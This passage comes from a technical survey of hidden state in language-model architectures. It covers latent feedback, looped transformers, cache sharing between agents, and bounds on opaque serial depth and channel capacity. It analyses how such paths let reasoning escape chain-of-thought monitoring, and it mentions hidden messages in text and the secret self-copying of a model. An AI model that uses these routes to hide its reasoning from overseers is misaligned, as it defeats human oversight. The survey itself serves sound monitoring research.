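Geiping and colleagues describe two more settings for the same trained model. In one, the model stops looping early on easy tokens, and later tokens attend to the "deepest available" state of each earlier token. This could mean that a loop reads the deepest entry only when its own entry is missing, in which case a late loop reads an earlier one and state moves up. It could also mean that every loop reads the deepest entry, in which case loop 1 at "is" reads the last loop at "Fido". An analyst would have to check the code to find out which is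 right. The other setting replaces the random starting state with the previous token's final state, so the last loop clearly feeds straight into the first. This saved one or two loops per token on average.

All these settings use the same weights, so an analyst who examined only the weights could not tell which carriers a system has. The rows of the matrix also depend on the program that runs the model.

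### Feeding the top layer back

In a looped transformer with shared slots, the downward path is a side effect. The full-bandwidth transformer is built to have one. At each step, Wang and colleagues combine the previous token's top-layer state, h(t−1), with the embedding of the token just sampled, e(t), and give the result to layer 1:

u(t) = W_H h(t−1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(t))

W_H and W_G are matrices learned in training, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The old state provides the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. In the three-layer example, h₃ of "Fido" would become part of the input to layer 1 at "is". Everything else stays the same, including the cache. The two extra multiplications take less than 1% of the computation for a token.

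Training is harder, because exact feedback prevents processing a text in parallel. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with repeated passes. The first pass is ordinary and yields a top state for every token. The second shifts those states one position to the right, combines each with the embedding there, and runs the whole text through the model again in parallel. A third pass does the same with the second pass's states. Every pass is scored on predicting the next token. After k passes, a token's state can influence inputs up to k − 1 positions later.

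Three passes in training were enough to keep the model stable, although the researchers don't know why. A model trained with at most two became unstable when they ran the feedback for longer. When 3% of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable through 30 feedback steps, and through 1,000 in a further test. The extra passes are needed only in the last quarter of training, so a developer could start from a partly trained ordinary model.

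The group trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These are their scores in percent after instruction tuning, for the 400-billion-token model that used the most computation, alongside ordinary transformers of the same size:

| Benchmark | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
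| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two columns of scores, since the weights are identical and only the feedback differs. Turning the feedback on raised scores on all four benchmarks by about one to four percentage points. The comparison with ordinary models is less direct because the extra passes meant that training took as much computation as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. The method therefore saves more data than computation. Wang and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to roughly 1.5 times as many training tokens, which matters to developers who are running short of good text.

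Feedback also made the written reasoning shorter. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on 200 billion tokens typically wrote less on MATH-500 with feedback on than with it off. The researchers had expected this, because the model can keep intermediate results in the state instead of writing them out. The effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained examples. The researchers suspect that imitating reasoning written by ordinary models teaches the model to spell everything out again, and suggest that training it on its own output might keep the reasoning short. Shorter reasoning makes answers cheaper for developers, but it may also mean that some steps are missing from the text an overseer reads. Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder.

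Restarting such a model by processing its text in the ordinary way does not restore its cache. During generation, the model received each generated token together with the previous token's top state, which ordinary processing leaves out. Replaying the run token by token recovers the cache but is slow, so the group tried rebuilding it with a few parallel passes, as in training, on four solutions averaging 420 tokens. After three passes, the keys and values were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Rounding left an error of about 1% even when the group supplied the true top states. The text therefore determines this state, provided the record shows where the prompt ended and generation began, but recovering it takes a special procedure.

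### Feedback into every layer

The top layer's state may not be the best one to feed back, since training shapes it to predict the next token, which the next step receives anyway. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in two models by feeding back the output of one block of layers at a time. Block 7 of 8 worked best in one model and block 8 of 10 in the other, but the advantage over the final block was small, and each result came from a single run.

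Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids choosing a single source. It treats the attention part and the MLP part of each of the L layers as separate sublayers, numbered from 1 to 2L. The input to sublayer l at token t is

h(t, l) = (1 − ρₗ) x(t, l) + ρₗ c(t, l) Σᵢ β(t, i→l) Mᵢ v(t−1, i),  with i running from l to 2L

Here x is the input the sublayer would normally receive, and v(t−1, i) is the output of sublayer i at the previous token. The matrix Mᵢ adapts that output for reuse, the weights β sum to one and depend on the content, and c adjusts the scale. The learned number ρₗ, which starts at 0.01, sets how much of the mixture comes from the previous token. Because the sum starts at l, each sublayer receives the previous token's outputs from its own depth and above, while ordinary attention already gives access to what lies below. In the three-layer example, layer 1 at "is" could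 draw on all three layers at "Fido". The design also adds a projection of the top state to each token's embedding.

Xiong and colleagues tested it on mixture-of-experts models of up to 4 billion parameters, which use only some of those parameters for each token. It did better than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tried. In the largest model, feedback raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0% and added about 1.1% to the computation needed for generation. Most of the benefit came from nearby layers. A version where each sublayer reads only its own depth and the next three kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in prediction. An overseer can't ignore these short links, because even a drop of one layer per token lets a chain continue for as long as the text does.

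Several other groups have built variations on this idea. Recycler, from ByteDance, adds the top state to the next embedding. T²MLR and P2N each connect one later layer to one earlier layer, and Tang and Lu's Turbo Connection uses several fixed links. Recirculation adds its link at inference time, which is another reason to examine the running system as well as the trained weights.

### Recurrent transformers and positions without text

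The latent recurrent transformer also passes a high-level state to the next token, but it feeds that state into the layers themselves as well as into their keys and values. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, write one step as

h(t) = F(E[x(t)], h(t−1); C)

where E[x(t)] is the token's embedding and C is the cache of earlier positions. In their smaller comparison, a 16-layer model of this kind predicted text as well as an ordinary 32-layer transformer. It had little more than half the parameters and took about half as long per token.

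They then added what they call thought tokens. After each word of text, the model runs one or more extra times, taking its own top state as input instead of an embedding, and only the last run predicts the next word. The keys and values from these runs stay in the cache, where later positions can attend to them, but unlike filler tokens, thought tokens don't appear in the text. One thought token per word gave, on average, 89% of the improvement from doubling the number of layers, with about 48% fewer parameters.

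The thought positions also show why an analyst needs the transitive closure. An earlier design, PonderLM-2, has thought positions too, but no direct link from a thought to the next word. Its feedback connections end at each thought, so an analyst who follows only those will miss the path that continues through ordinary attention. Suppose a thought position follows "Fido". Its input is h₃ of "Fido", and layer 1 makes a key and a value from that input. Layer 1 at "is" attends to earlier positions, including the thought, so it reads state made from h₃ of "Fido". The top state has then reached the bottom layer of the next word, and the same can happen at every word after that.

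Huang and colleagues also point out that information from a thought remains accessible through attention. When they removed the direct link from their model, its performance fell towards that of PonderLM-2, so the link evidently does something that attention does less well. But removing the link would not close the downward path.

### Latent memories

Xiong and colleagues trace this line of work back to the Feedback Transformer of 2020. At each token, this model combines the outputs of all its layers into a single memory vector. Every layer at later tokens attends to these vectors instead of the usual keys and values, so any layer can affect any other. The design never scaled because it has to process training texts one token at a time. The multi-pass methods have since removed much of that obstacle.

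A system can also save latent state and load it in a later session. Liu's survey includes persistent memory in what language-model agents exchange. If the memory is an ordinary cache, the text it was computed from determines its contents. Once that text is gone, nobody can rebuild the memory to check the saved copy. For stored memories, the last column of the matrix therefore depends on record-keeping as well as architecture.

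### State passed between agents

Many systems use several language models, or several copies of one, as agents with different roles. A planner may write instructions for a coder, for example, and a critic may comment on the result. Normally they exchange text, which also serves as a record. In latent communication, one agent gives another its internal state directly. Liu reviews 18 methods published by July 2026 and sorts them by what they send:

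- Embeddings: CIPHER averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by probability, so the receiver also learns about words the sender didn't choose.
- Hidden states: Interlat and ThoughtComm, among others, send the output of a layer.
- Caches: Cache-to-Cache, KVComm and LatentMAS send keys and values, so the receiver can continue as if it had processed the sender's text itself.

The aim is to save the time agents spend writing and reading messages, and to keep details that a short message would leave out. Liu expects this to be useful when agents work closely together on intermediate steps that no user needs to see, have compatible internal representations, and must respond quickly.

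Methods differ in which layers write and read the state. Some methods connect the sender's last layer to the receiver's first, which creates a downward path. Others match layers one to one, so state still moves only upward within each exchange.

Agents can pass a cache to send a message, but some systems do it only to avoid processing the same text twice. If the receiver's own record also includes that text, the transfer just saves recomputation, as a cache does within a single transformer. When the receiver gets the cache without the text, its conversation record is missing some of the information it is using. An overseer would then need the sender's text too, and some methods never produce any text for the message itself.

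A cache shared between agents is the carrier closest to what the classical analysts meant by a covert channel, because two agents with different roles and permissions are separate programs. If a policy allows them to communicate only in text, the shared cache is a covert channel in the original sense.

### The matrix filled in

In the table, l stands for any layer. "Yes" in the last column means that an exact replay of the run, with the same settings and the end of the prompt marked, would reproduce the state. The table includes the sampled token for comparison.

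| Carrier | Written by | Read at a later token by | Same state after a text-only restart | Determined by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | Top layer | Layer 1 | Yes | It is the text |
| Standard cache | Layer l − 1 | Layer l | Yes | Yes |
| Cache shared with higher layers | Layer l − 1 or lower | Layer l | Yes | Yes |
| Linear recurrent state | Layer l − 1 and the old state of layer l | Layer l | Yes | Yes |
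| Loops with separate slots | Each loop | The same loop | Nearly | Yes, with the random start |
| Ten loops in five slots | Loops 6 to 10 | Loops 1 to 5 | No | Yes, with the random start |
| Loops started from the previous token's state | Last loop | First loop | No | Yes, with the random start |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top layer | Layer 1 | No, but close after three or four passes | Yes |
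| Attention Latent Feedback | Layer l and above | Layer l | No | Yes |
| Latent recurrent transformer | Top layer | Layers throughout the stack | No | Yes |
| Thought positions | Top layer | Layer 1 and above | No, unless the thoughts are run again | Yes |
| Feedback Transformer memory | All layers | All layers | Only token by token | Yes |
| State passed between agents | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | No | Only with the sender's record |

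The last column hardly distinguishes the designs, because within a single model the text determines almost all the hidden state, including state that has been carried a long way without appearing in the text. The columns for writing, reading and restarts are more useful. Within a single model, the states that one parallel pass can't restore are exactly those that can move from a later layer to an earlier one. The pass has to compute layer 1 for all tokens before any token has reached the top layer, so it can't supply layer 1 with a later layer's result.

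Someone who can run a model but doesn't trust its documentation could therefore record the state while the model writes, rebuild it from the text in one parallel pass, and compare the two. A difference much larger than rounding error would suggest a downward path, or some source of randomness that the text doesn't record.

### Which designs are in use

Transformers use the standard cache whenever they generate text. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers are also available, and Filippova and colleagues cite Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as an example. Looping is also used outside research prototypes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle layers three times. Whether this looping creates a downward path depends on how the loops store their keys and values.

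Designs with a deliberate downward path are known only from research. Researchers have tried the full-bandwidth transformer at 1 billion parameters, Attention Latent Feedback at up to 4 billion, and latent recurrent transformers at similar or smaller sizes. Slot sharing works in Huginn, a model its makers call a proof of concept. Most of the latent communication methods in Liu's survey are also research prototypes, although they can build on the software that companies already use to store and move caches.

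Some parts of adopting latent feedback would be easy. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, got their model running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with little change to the way it generates text. But their method doesn't yet work with multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by producing several tokens at once. It also complicates reinforcement learning on text from another model, because the probability of each token depends on state that has to be reconstructed first. And nobody has shown that the gains hold in models as large as those leading companies sell.

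Those companies generally don't publish enough about their architectures for an outsider to fill in the matrix, and researchers disagree about what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does between tokens. So "research only" means no deployment is publicly known.

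## Bounding the number of reasoning steps that can stay hidden

A path from a late layer back to an early one lets hidden reasoning continue from token to token. Comparing designs requires knowing how many dependent steps each one allows between pieces of readable text. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because layers do different amounts of work. Attention involves a longer sequence of operations than a plain matrix multiplication, and it is unclear whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, should count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid these questions by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

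### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a computation down into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that each carry one number and never form a loop. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would also determine how long the computation takes, however many gates there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. Because no gate takes more than two numbers, a long sum needs several levels. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, for a depth of three levels. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. Neural networks consist mostly of long sums,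 so this rule accounts for much of their depth.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. This excludes a lookup table that lists the answer to every possible input. Finding the minimum for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The network's code describes such a circuit.

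The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The network performs 24 multiplications, but its depth is 9 because the multiplications within a layer happen at the same time. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add one level to each of the two sums and bring the depth to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units to the original network would bring it to 13.

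### Cutting the circuit at the text

When a model generates text, its whole run forms one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every generated token. Each copy takes in the prompt and the tokens from all the copies before it. The analyst marks the nodes that people can read, including the prompt and the output. The opaque serial depth is then the longest path from one readable node to another that doesn't pass through a third. The algorithm for bounding it is short:

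1. Start at a readable node and work backwards through the operations that produce it.
2. At each operation, add its own depth to the greatest depth among its inputs. Combining n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up.
3. Stop following a branch when it reaches another readable node.
4. Do this for every readable node and keep the largest total.

In a standard transformer, every token can be read, so the longest path of computation without a readable step is a single pass through the layers. This path is longest for the last token, which attends to the most text.

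Google's Gemma 3 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and the depth of each comes to 169:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| MLP | 28 |
| Four normalisations | 68 |
| Two additions to the running vector | 2 |

The other four layers attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length. The embedding lookup, final normalisation and vocabulary scoring add 48, for a total of 4,490. Attention includes a further normalisation, which accounts for 14 of attention's depth of 71. Normalisation therefore makes up almost half the depth of the short-range layers, though it only rescales vectors. The total is a count of operations that must happen in order, most of which are nothing like steps in an argument.

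The same calculation for four Gemma 3 models gives these bounds, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Layers | Formula | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

From the smallest of the four to the largest, the number of parameters grows 27-fold and the depth only 2.6-fold.

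Calculating a bound by hand can take hours, so the group also published a program that reads a model's code and produces one in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, mainly because it misses shortcuts such as folding a separate addition into a sum the network is already computing. The group used it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, got 4,096, and concluded that such designs probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. But that model had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens. In the newer Gemma 4 family, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter model that activates about 4 billion parameters per token, and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model. Both figures are upper bounds, so part of the gap could come from how loose each bound is, but they don't support a general rule that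 mixture-of-experts models have lower depth.

### Why the cache adds width and hardly any depth

The formulas show that a longer text, and so a larger cache, adds little depth. In Gemma 3 1B, going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 gives the long-range layers 32 times as many stored keys and values to read, but raises the depth by less than 1%, from 4,450 to 4,490.

The increase is so small because attention combines stored states by adding them up, so a longer text adds mostly parallel work. Each long-range layer has two sums over all T tokens, one to normalize the attention weights and one to combine the values. The circuit can add the terms in pairs, so each sum takes log₂ T levels, and two sums in each of four layers take 8 log₂ T levels in total.

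Filler tokens have the same effect. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes them as a way to make computation wider, and cites proofs that they are strictly less powerful than a chain of thought, which makes it deeper. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve these problems if a single gate may count any number of inputs. Repeating the layers about (log n)ᵈ times for an input of length n adds depth that filler cannot, and extends the solvable problems to TCᵈ, the corresponding class for circuits whose depth grows at that rate.

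Long hidden reasoning may also need width to store its results. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) discuss a construction in which a looped transformer reproduces m steps of a deterministic chain of thought in m loops. The construction also uses m extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so they caution against attributing the result to the loops alone.

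### Designs with longer hidden chains

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derive how depth grows for different architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors, T the number of tokens and C the number of hidden thoughts. O(…) means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
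| Standard transformer | O(L (log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous chain of thought, if unreadable | O(L C (log T + log D)) |
| Persistent memory of unreadable state | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network with L layers and T tokens, an opaque path can go up a layer or across to the next token, but never down, so it has at most L + T steps. A continuous chain of thought returns the model's final state to the bottom of the stack in place of a token, so the path climbs all L layers again for every thought. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts, and leaving out the logarithms, the bounds are 100 steps for the transformer, 1,100 for the recurrent network and 100,000 for the continuous chain. Persistent memory has no such limit because a model can read a stored state, process it further and store the result in every session.

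### A thousand swaps in ten rounds

The bound for recurrent networks is too high for some of them, because a long series of steps doesn't always require a long chain of computation. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with 1,000 swaps, and a model must work out where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to track the cups through each swap in turn, which takes 1,000 dependent steps.

The model can also combine swaps before it knows where any cup is. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 has the same effect as one rearrangement:

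- the cup in position 1 moves to position 3
- the cup in position 2 moves to position 1
- the cup in position 3 moves to position 2

A second part of the network can combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time, a third part the fifth and sixth, and so on. The first round turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements. Further rounds of pairing reduce the number as follows, with an odd one left over waiting for the next round:

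1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, a single rearrangement describes the whole shuffle. Each round takes a few operations, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so a million swaps would need 20 rounds.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate T steps of any process with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, using a number of layers proportional to log T. Its vectors store what each possible state would turn into, instead of the current state. One layer is enough to tell whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times, because attention can count all the flips at once. But if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough to track rearrangements of five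 objects over sequences of every length. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) uses this task as a test for that reason, and notes that it gets harder for a model of fixed depth as the sequence grows.

Trained models do regroup steps like this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They changed the start of a sequence, then restored activations from the original run one layer at a time to see which positions still affected the answer. The stretch of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, which is what pairing would produce. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used pairing for the rest. No model showed signs of going through the rearrangements one by one.

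The models in that experiment were accurate up to roughly the length they had trained on, then accuracy fell steeply. Liu, Ash and colleagues also found that learned shortcuts often failed on unfamiliar inputs, including longer ones. The space needed to store the combined steps is a more basic limit. In their general construction, the model's width grows in proportion to the number of possible states. Cups are an easy case because five numbers describe any rearrangement of five cups. A process that tracks 100 independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and no model could store what each state would turn into unless the process's rules had helpful structure.

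The reasoning needed for some useful problems probably can't be shortened much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. If common conjectures hold, no circuit of reasonable size and low depth solves that problem in general. This supports the idea that long planning has to pass through the text. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular harmful plan could be much easier.

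Linear recurrent layers can use the same regrouping as the cups. Suppose each token changes a stored state h by multiplying it by a and adding b. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) shows that two such updates in a row make another of the same form:

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two linear updates combine into one whose multiplier and addition take up no more room than the originals, so combining updates in pairs takes only about log₂ T rounds for T tokens. Circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of acceptable size, so the lower figure applies to a linear layer even if the program updates the state token by token. Nonlinear updates generally can't be combined this compactly, and for them the bound that grows with T may be close to the true depth.

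Regrouping makes a low depth less reassuring to an overseer. A person might need a thousand lines to write out the shuffle, while a model with enough layers could do it in one pass. The bound still holds, since each of the ten rounds of pairing counts as a hidden round, but it doesn't limit how many lines of a person's written work those rounds can replace.

### What counts as a readable step

A model's opaque depth depends on which nodes the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether a node is readable. The first is to check whether a monitor that sees only that node can answer questions about what the model is doing. For example, researchers could add a hint to some prompts and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought which prompts had one. The second, more demanding test is to search for questions that the monitor gets wrong.

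The second way is to look at how training shaped the node. The model should have learned to produce it by imitating human writing, and other training pressures should be weak. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is one such pressure, because it rewards text for being useful to the model. The group thinks the chain of thought in current models is still readable, but that much more of this training could change that. A researcher can check by paraphrasing the text. If the model was using only the ordinary meaning of the words, it should do about as well as before.

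Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into fixed rules about training and vocabulary. They also require that no training signal flows backwards through the text as if it were an adjustable set of numbers, since that could reshape it to suit the next layer without regard to its meaning. Their rules and the judgement of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lead to different verdicts on some designs:

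| What the model passes to its next step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought after heavy reinforcement learning | Possibly unreadable | Readable |
| Drafts from a diffusion model that passes on only tokens | Readable | Readable |
| A weighted blend of several possible tokens | Readable | Unreadable |
| Continuous thoughts | Depends on how training shaped them | Unreadable |

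The upper bound on DiffusionGemma's depth depends heavily on whether people can read what the model carries between passes over its draft. It carries tokens together with a blend of possible tokens for each position. The bound is 608,016 if the blends are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The developers tested this by keeping only the eight likeliest tokens in each blend, or only those with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. With the probability limit, the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final word or at a word nearby. This is good evidence that people can read the blends in this model. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model as deep under their rules, and they expect this kind of interpretation to become less effective as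 models grow.

Even a readable step may not explain the step after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" after one pass and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why. A written chain of thought usually includes some reasons, but the measure does not account for them.

### An approximate formula

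Sheffield and colleagues call their version natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, or NLS depth. Besides the rules for readable text, they change the gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, this gives approximately

NLS depth ≈ L (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

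with both logarithms rounded up. Most of the depth comes from sums inside matrix multiplications. In each layer, four of them run over a number of terms that grows with the width, and one runs over the length of the text. The constant 17 covers the rest for typical proportions, in which the hidden part of the MLP is four times as wide as the running vector and each attention head has about 128 dimensions.

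Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, its depth is

100 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 8,600

Doubling the length of the text adds 100 to the depth, doubling the model's width adds 400, and doubling the number of layers adds 8,600. With a text of one token the depth would be 6,900, so the other 131,071 tokens increase it by only about a quarter.

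For Gemma 3 1B, the formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,976. Their more careful calculation gives 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Much of the difference comes from the gates. The model uses 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and one gate can do several simple operations at once. Sheffield and colleagues also compute the normalisation factors alongside other operations instead of after them. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition and were calculated with similar care.

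Among open models that write a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly because developers mostly make models wider or add experts. In open models, it has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If this trend and the historical growth in training computation both continue, depth would rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A change of architecture could raise depth far more in a single release.

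Two open models have much more depth per layer than the others. One of them, Kimi-K3, uses a kind of linear recurrent layer whose updates are harder to regroup than simple multiplications and additions. Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth mildly concerning, but less so than the same depth reached by stacking more layers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets most of its depth from a normalisation procedure that runs twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run repeats a small calculation many times and adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. Removing the procedure would shorten the deepest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path runs alongside it. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better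 measure might give less weight to paths that involve very little computation.

### Does latent feedback add depth?

Two seemingly conflicting claims about the depth of the full-bandwidth transformer are both right because they count different paths. Wang and colleagues write that the latent feedback in their design adds no asymptotic depth during decoding, while Sheffield and colleagues use the same design as an example of one that greatly raises depth.

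Wang and colleagues count every path. In an ordinary transformer, each token depends on the one before it, so generating T tokens already involves a chain of about T trips through L layers. Feedback leaves that total unchanged apart from the small cost of mixing in the old state. NLS depth counts only the parts of a path between readable steps. In an ordinary transformer, the sampled token cuts the path after each trip. With feedback, the top state travels to the next token alongside the text, and nothing cuts that route. For the 100-layer model above, generating 1,000 tokens at a depth of about 8,600 each, the figures would be roughly:

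| Model | Longest path of any kind | Longest path that avoids the text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 8.6 million | 8,600 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |

Feedback therefore leaves the amount of serial computation about the same but allows all of it to stay hidden. The figure in the lower right corner is the maximum the connections permit, and a model trained this way might use only a small part of it. Processing the prompt twice, as Wang and colleagues sometimes do, adds some depth even when we count every path.

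The same ambiguity affects a public statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, objects that this doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole output. In a looped model whose loops share cache slots, the depth for each token can be small while a hidden chain grows with every token. The statement therefore rules out a long hidden chain only if Pachocki meant the longest path through a whole output that doesn't pass through text. A reader of the post replied that other OpenAI statements indicate that Astra has no such recurrence.

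### What the bound doesn't limit

Depth limits how many hidden operations can run in sequence, but far more hidden computation can run in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of many agents that reason in latent state. If these agents start to exchange that state directly instead of writing messages, the longest chain of hidden operations may barely change, while the amount of computation with no readable step grows with the number of agents. They propose tracking that amount separately, as the total number of arithmetic operations in the largest group of models connected by anything other than text.

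The bound on depth is the same whether a model is writing a poem or planning a break-in. Connecting this bound to harm requires assuming that dangerous acts take long planning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model, which they expect would involve developing a strategy and revising it repeatedly.

Two models with the same depth can also differ in how much reasoning they do with it. Developers can train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one forward pass, which shortens the text and leaves NLS depth unchanged. A shallow model that learns from the outputs of a much deeper one might learn skills it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its text.

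## Bounding how much information the state can carry

Opaque serial depth limits the number of consecutive hidden steps, but not how much information passes between them. Classical analysts measured this information as channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. The capacity of a standard transformer's cache is enormous if one counts all the stored bits, but zero if one counts only information not already in the text.

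### Counting the messages a channel can carry

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among M equally likely messages carries log₂ M bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used this to define the capacity of a channel without noise. If N(T) is the number of different messages a sender can transmit in time T, the capacity is

C = log₂ N(T) / T, in the limit of large T

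A teletype with 32 symbols of equal length carries 5 bits per symbol. At ten symbols a second, its capacity is 50 bits per second.

Counting is harder when symbols take different times. In a timing channel that Millen analysed in 1989, one program requests a service while another, which has access to secrets, either leaves the request alone or slows it down. The reply arrives after one tick of the clock or after two, and the waiting program reads the difference as a 0 or a 1. Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, derive the capacity by counting messages. A message that lasts t ticks begins either with the short symbol, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with the long one, which leaves t − 2. The number of messages is therefore

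N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2)

| Ticks | Different messages | Bits per tick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.580 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.690 |

For long messages, each extra tick multiplies the count by nearly the same factor, x. Substituting powers of x into the equation gives x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per tick. A sender who used both symbols equally often would transmit one bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.667 bits per tick. To reach capacity, the short symbol has to make up 61.8% of the symbols sent.

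Sometimes the time a symbol takes also depends on the previous symbol, for instance because that symbol left a shared table full. In that case, the analyst writes one such equation for each state of the channel and solves them together.

Noise requires a different definition, because the receiver may not be able to tell which message the sender chose. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, brought Shannon's definition for noisy channels into computer security. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Hélouët and Roumy (2011), in *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, describe entropy as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a value. If X is what the sender does and Y is what the receiver sees, the information that gets through is

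I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

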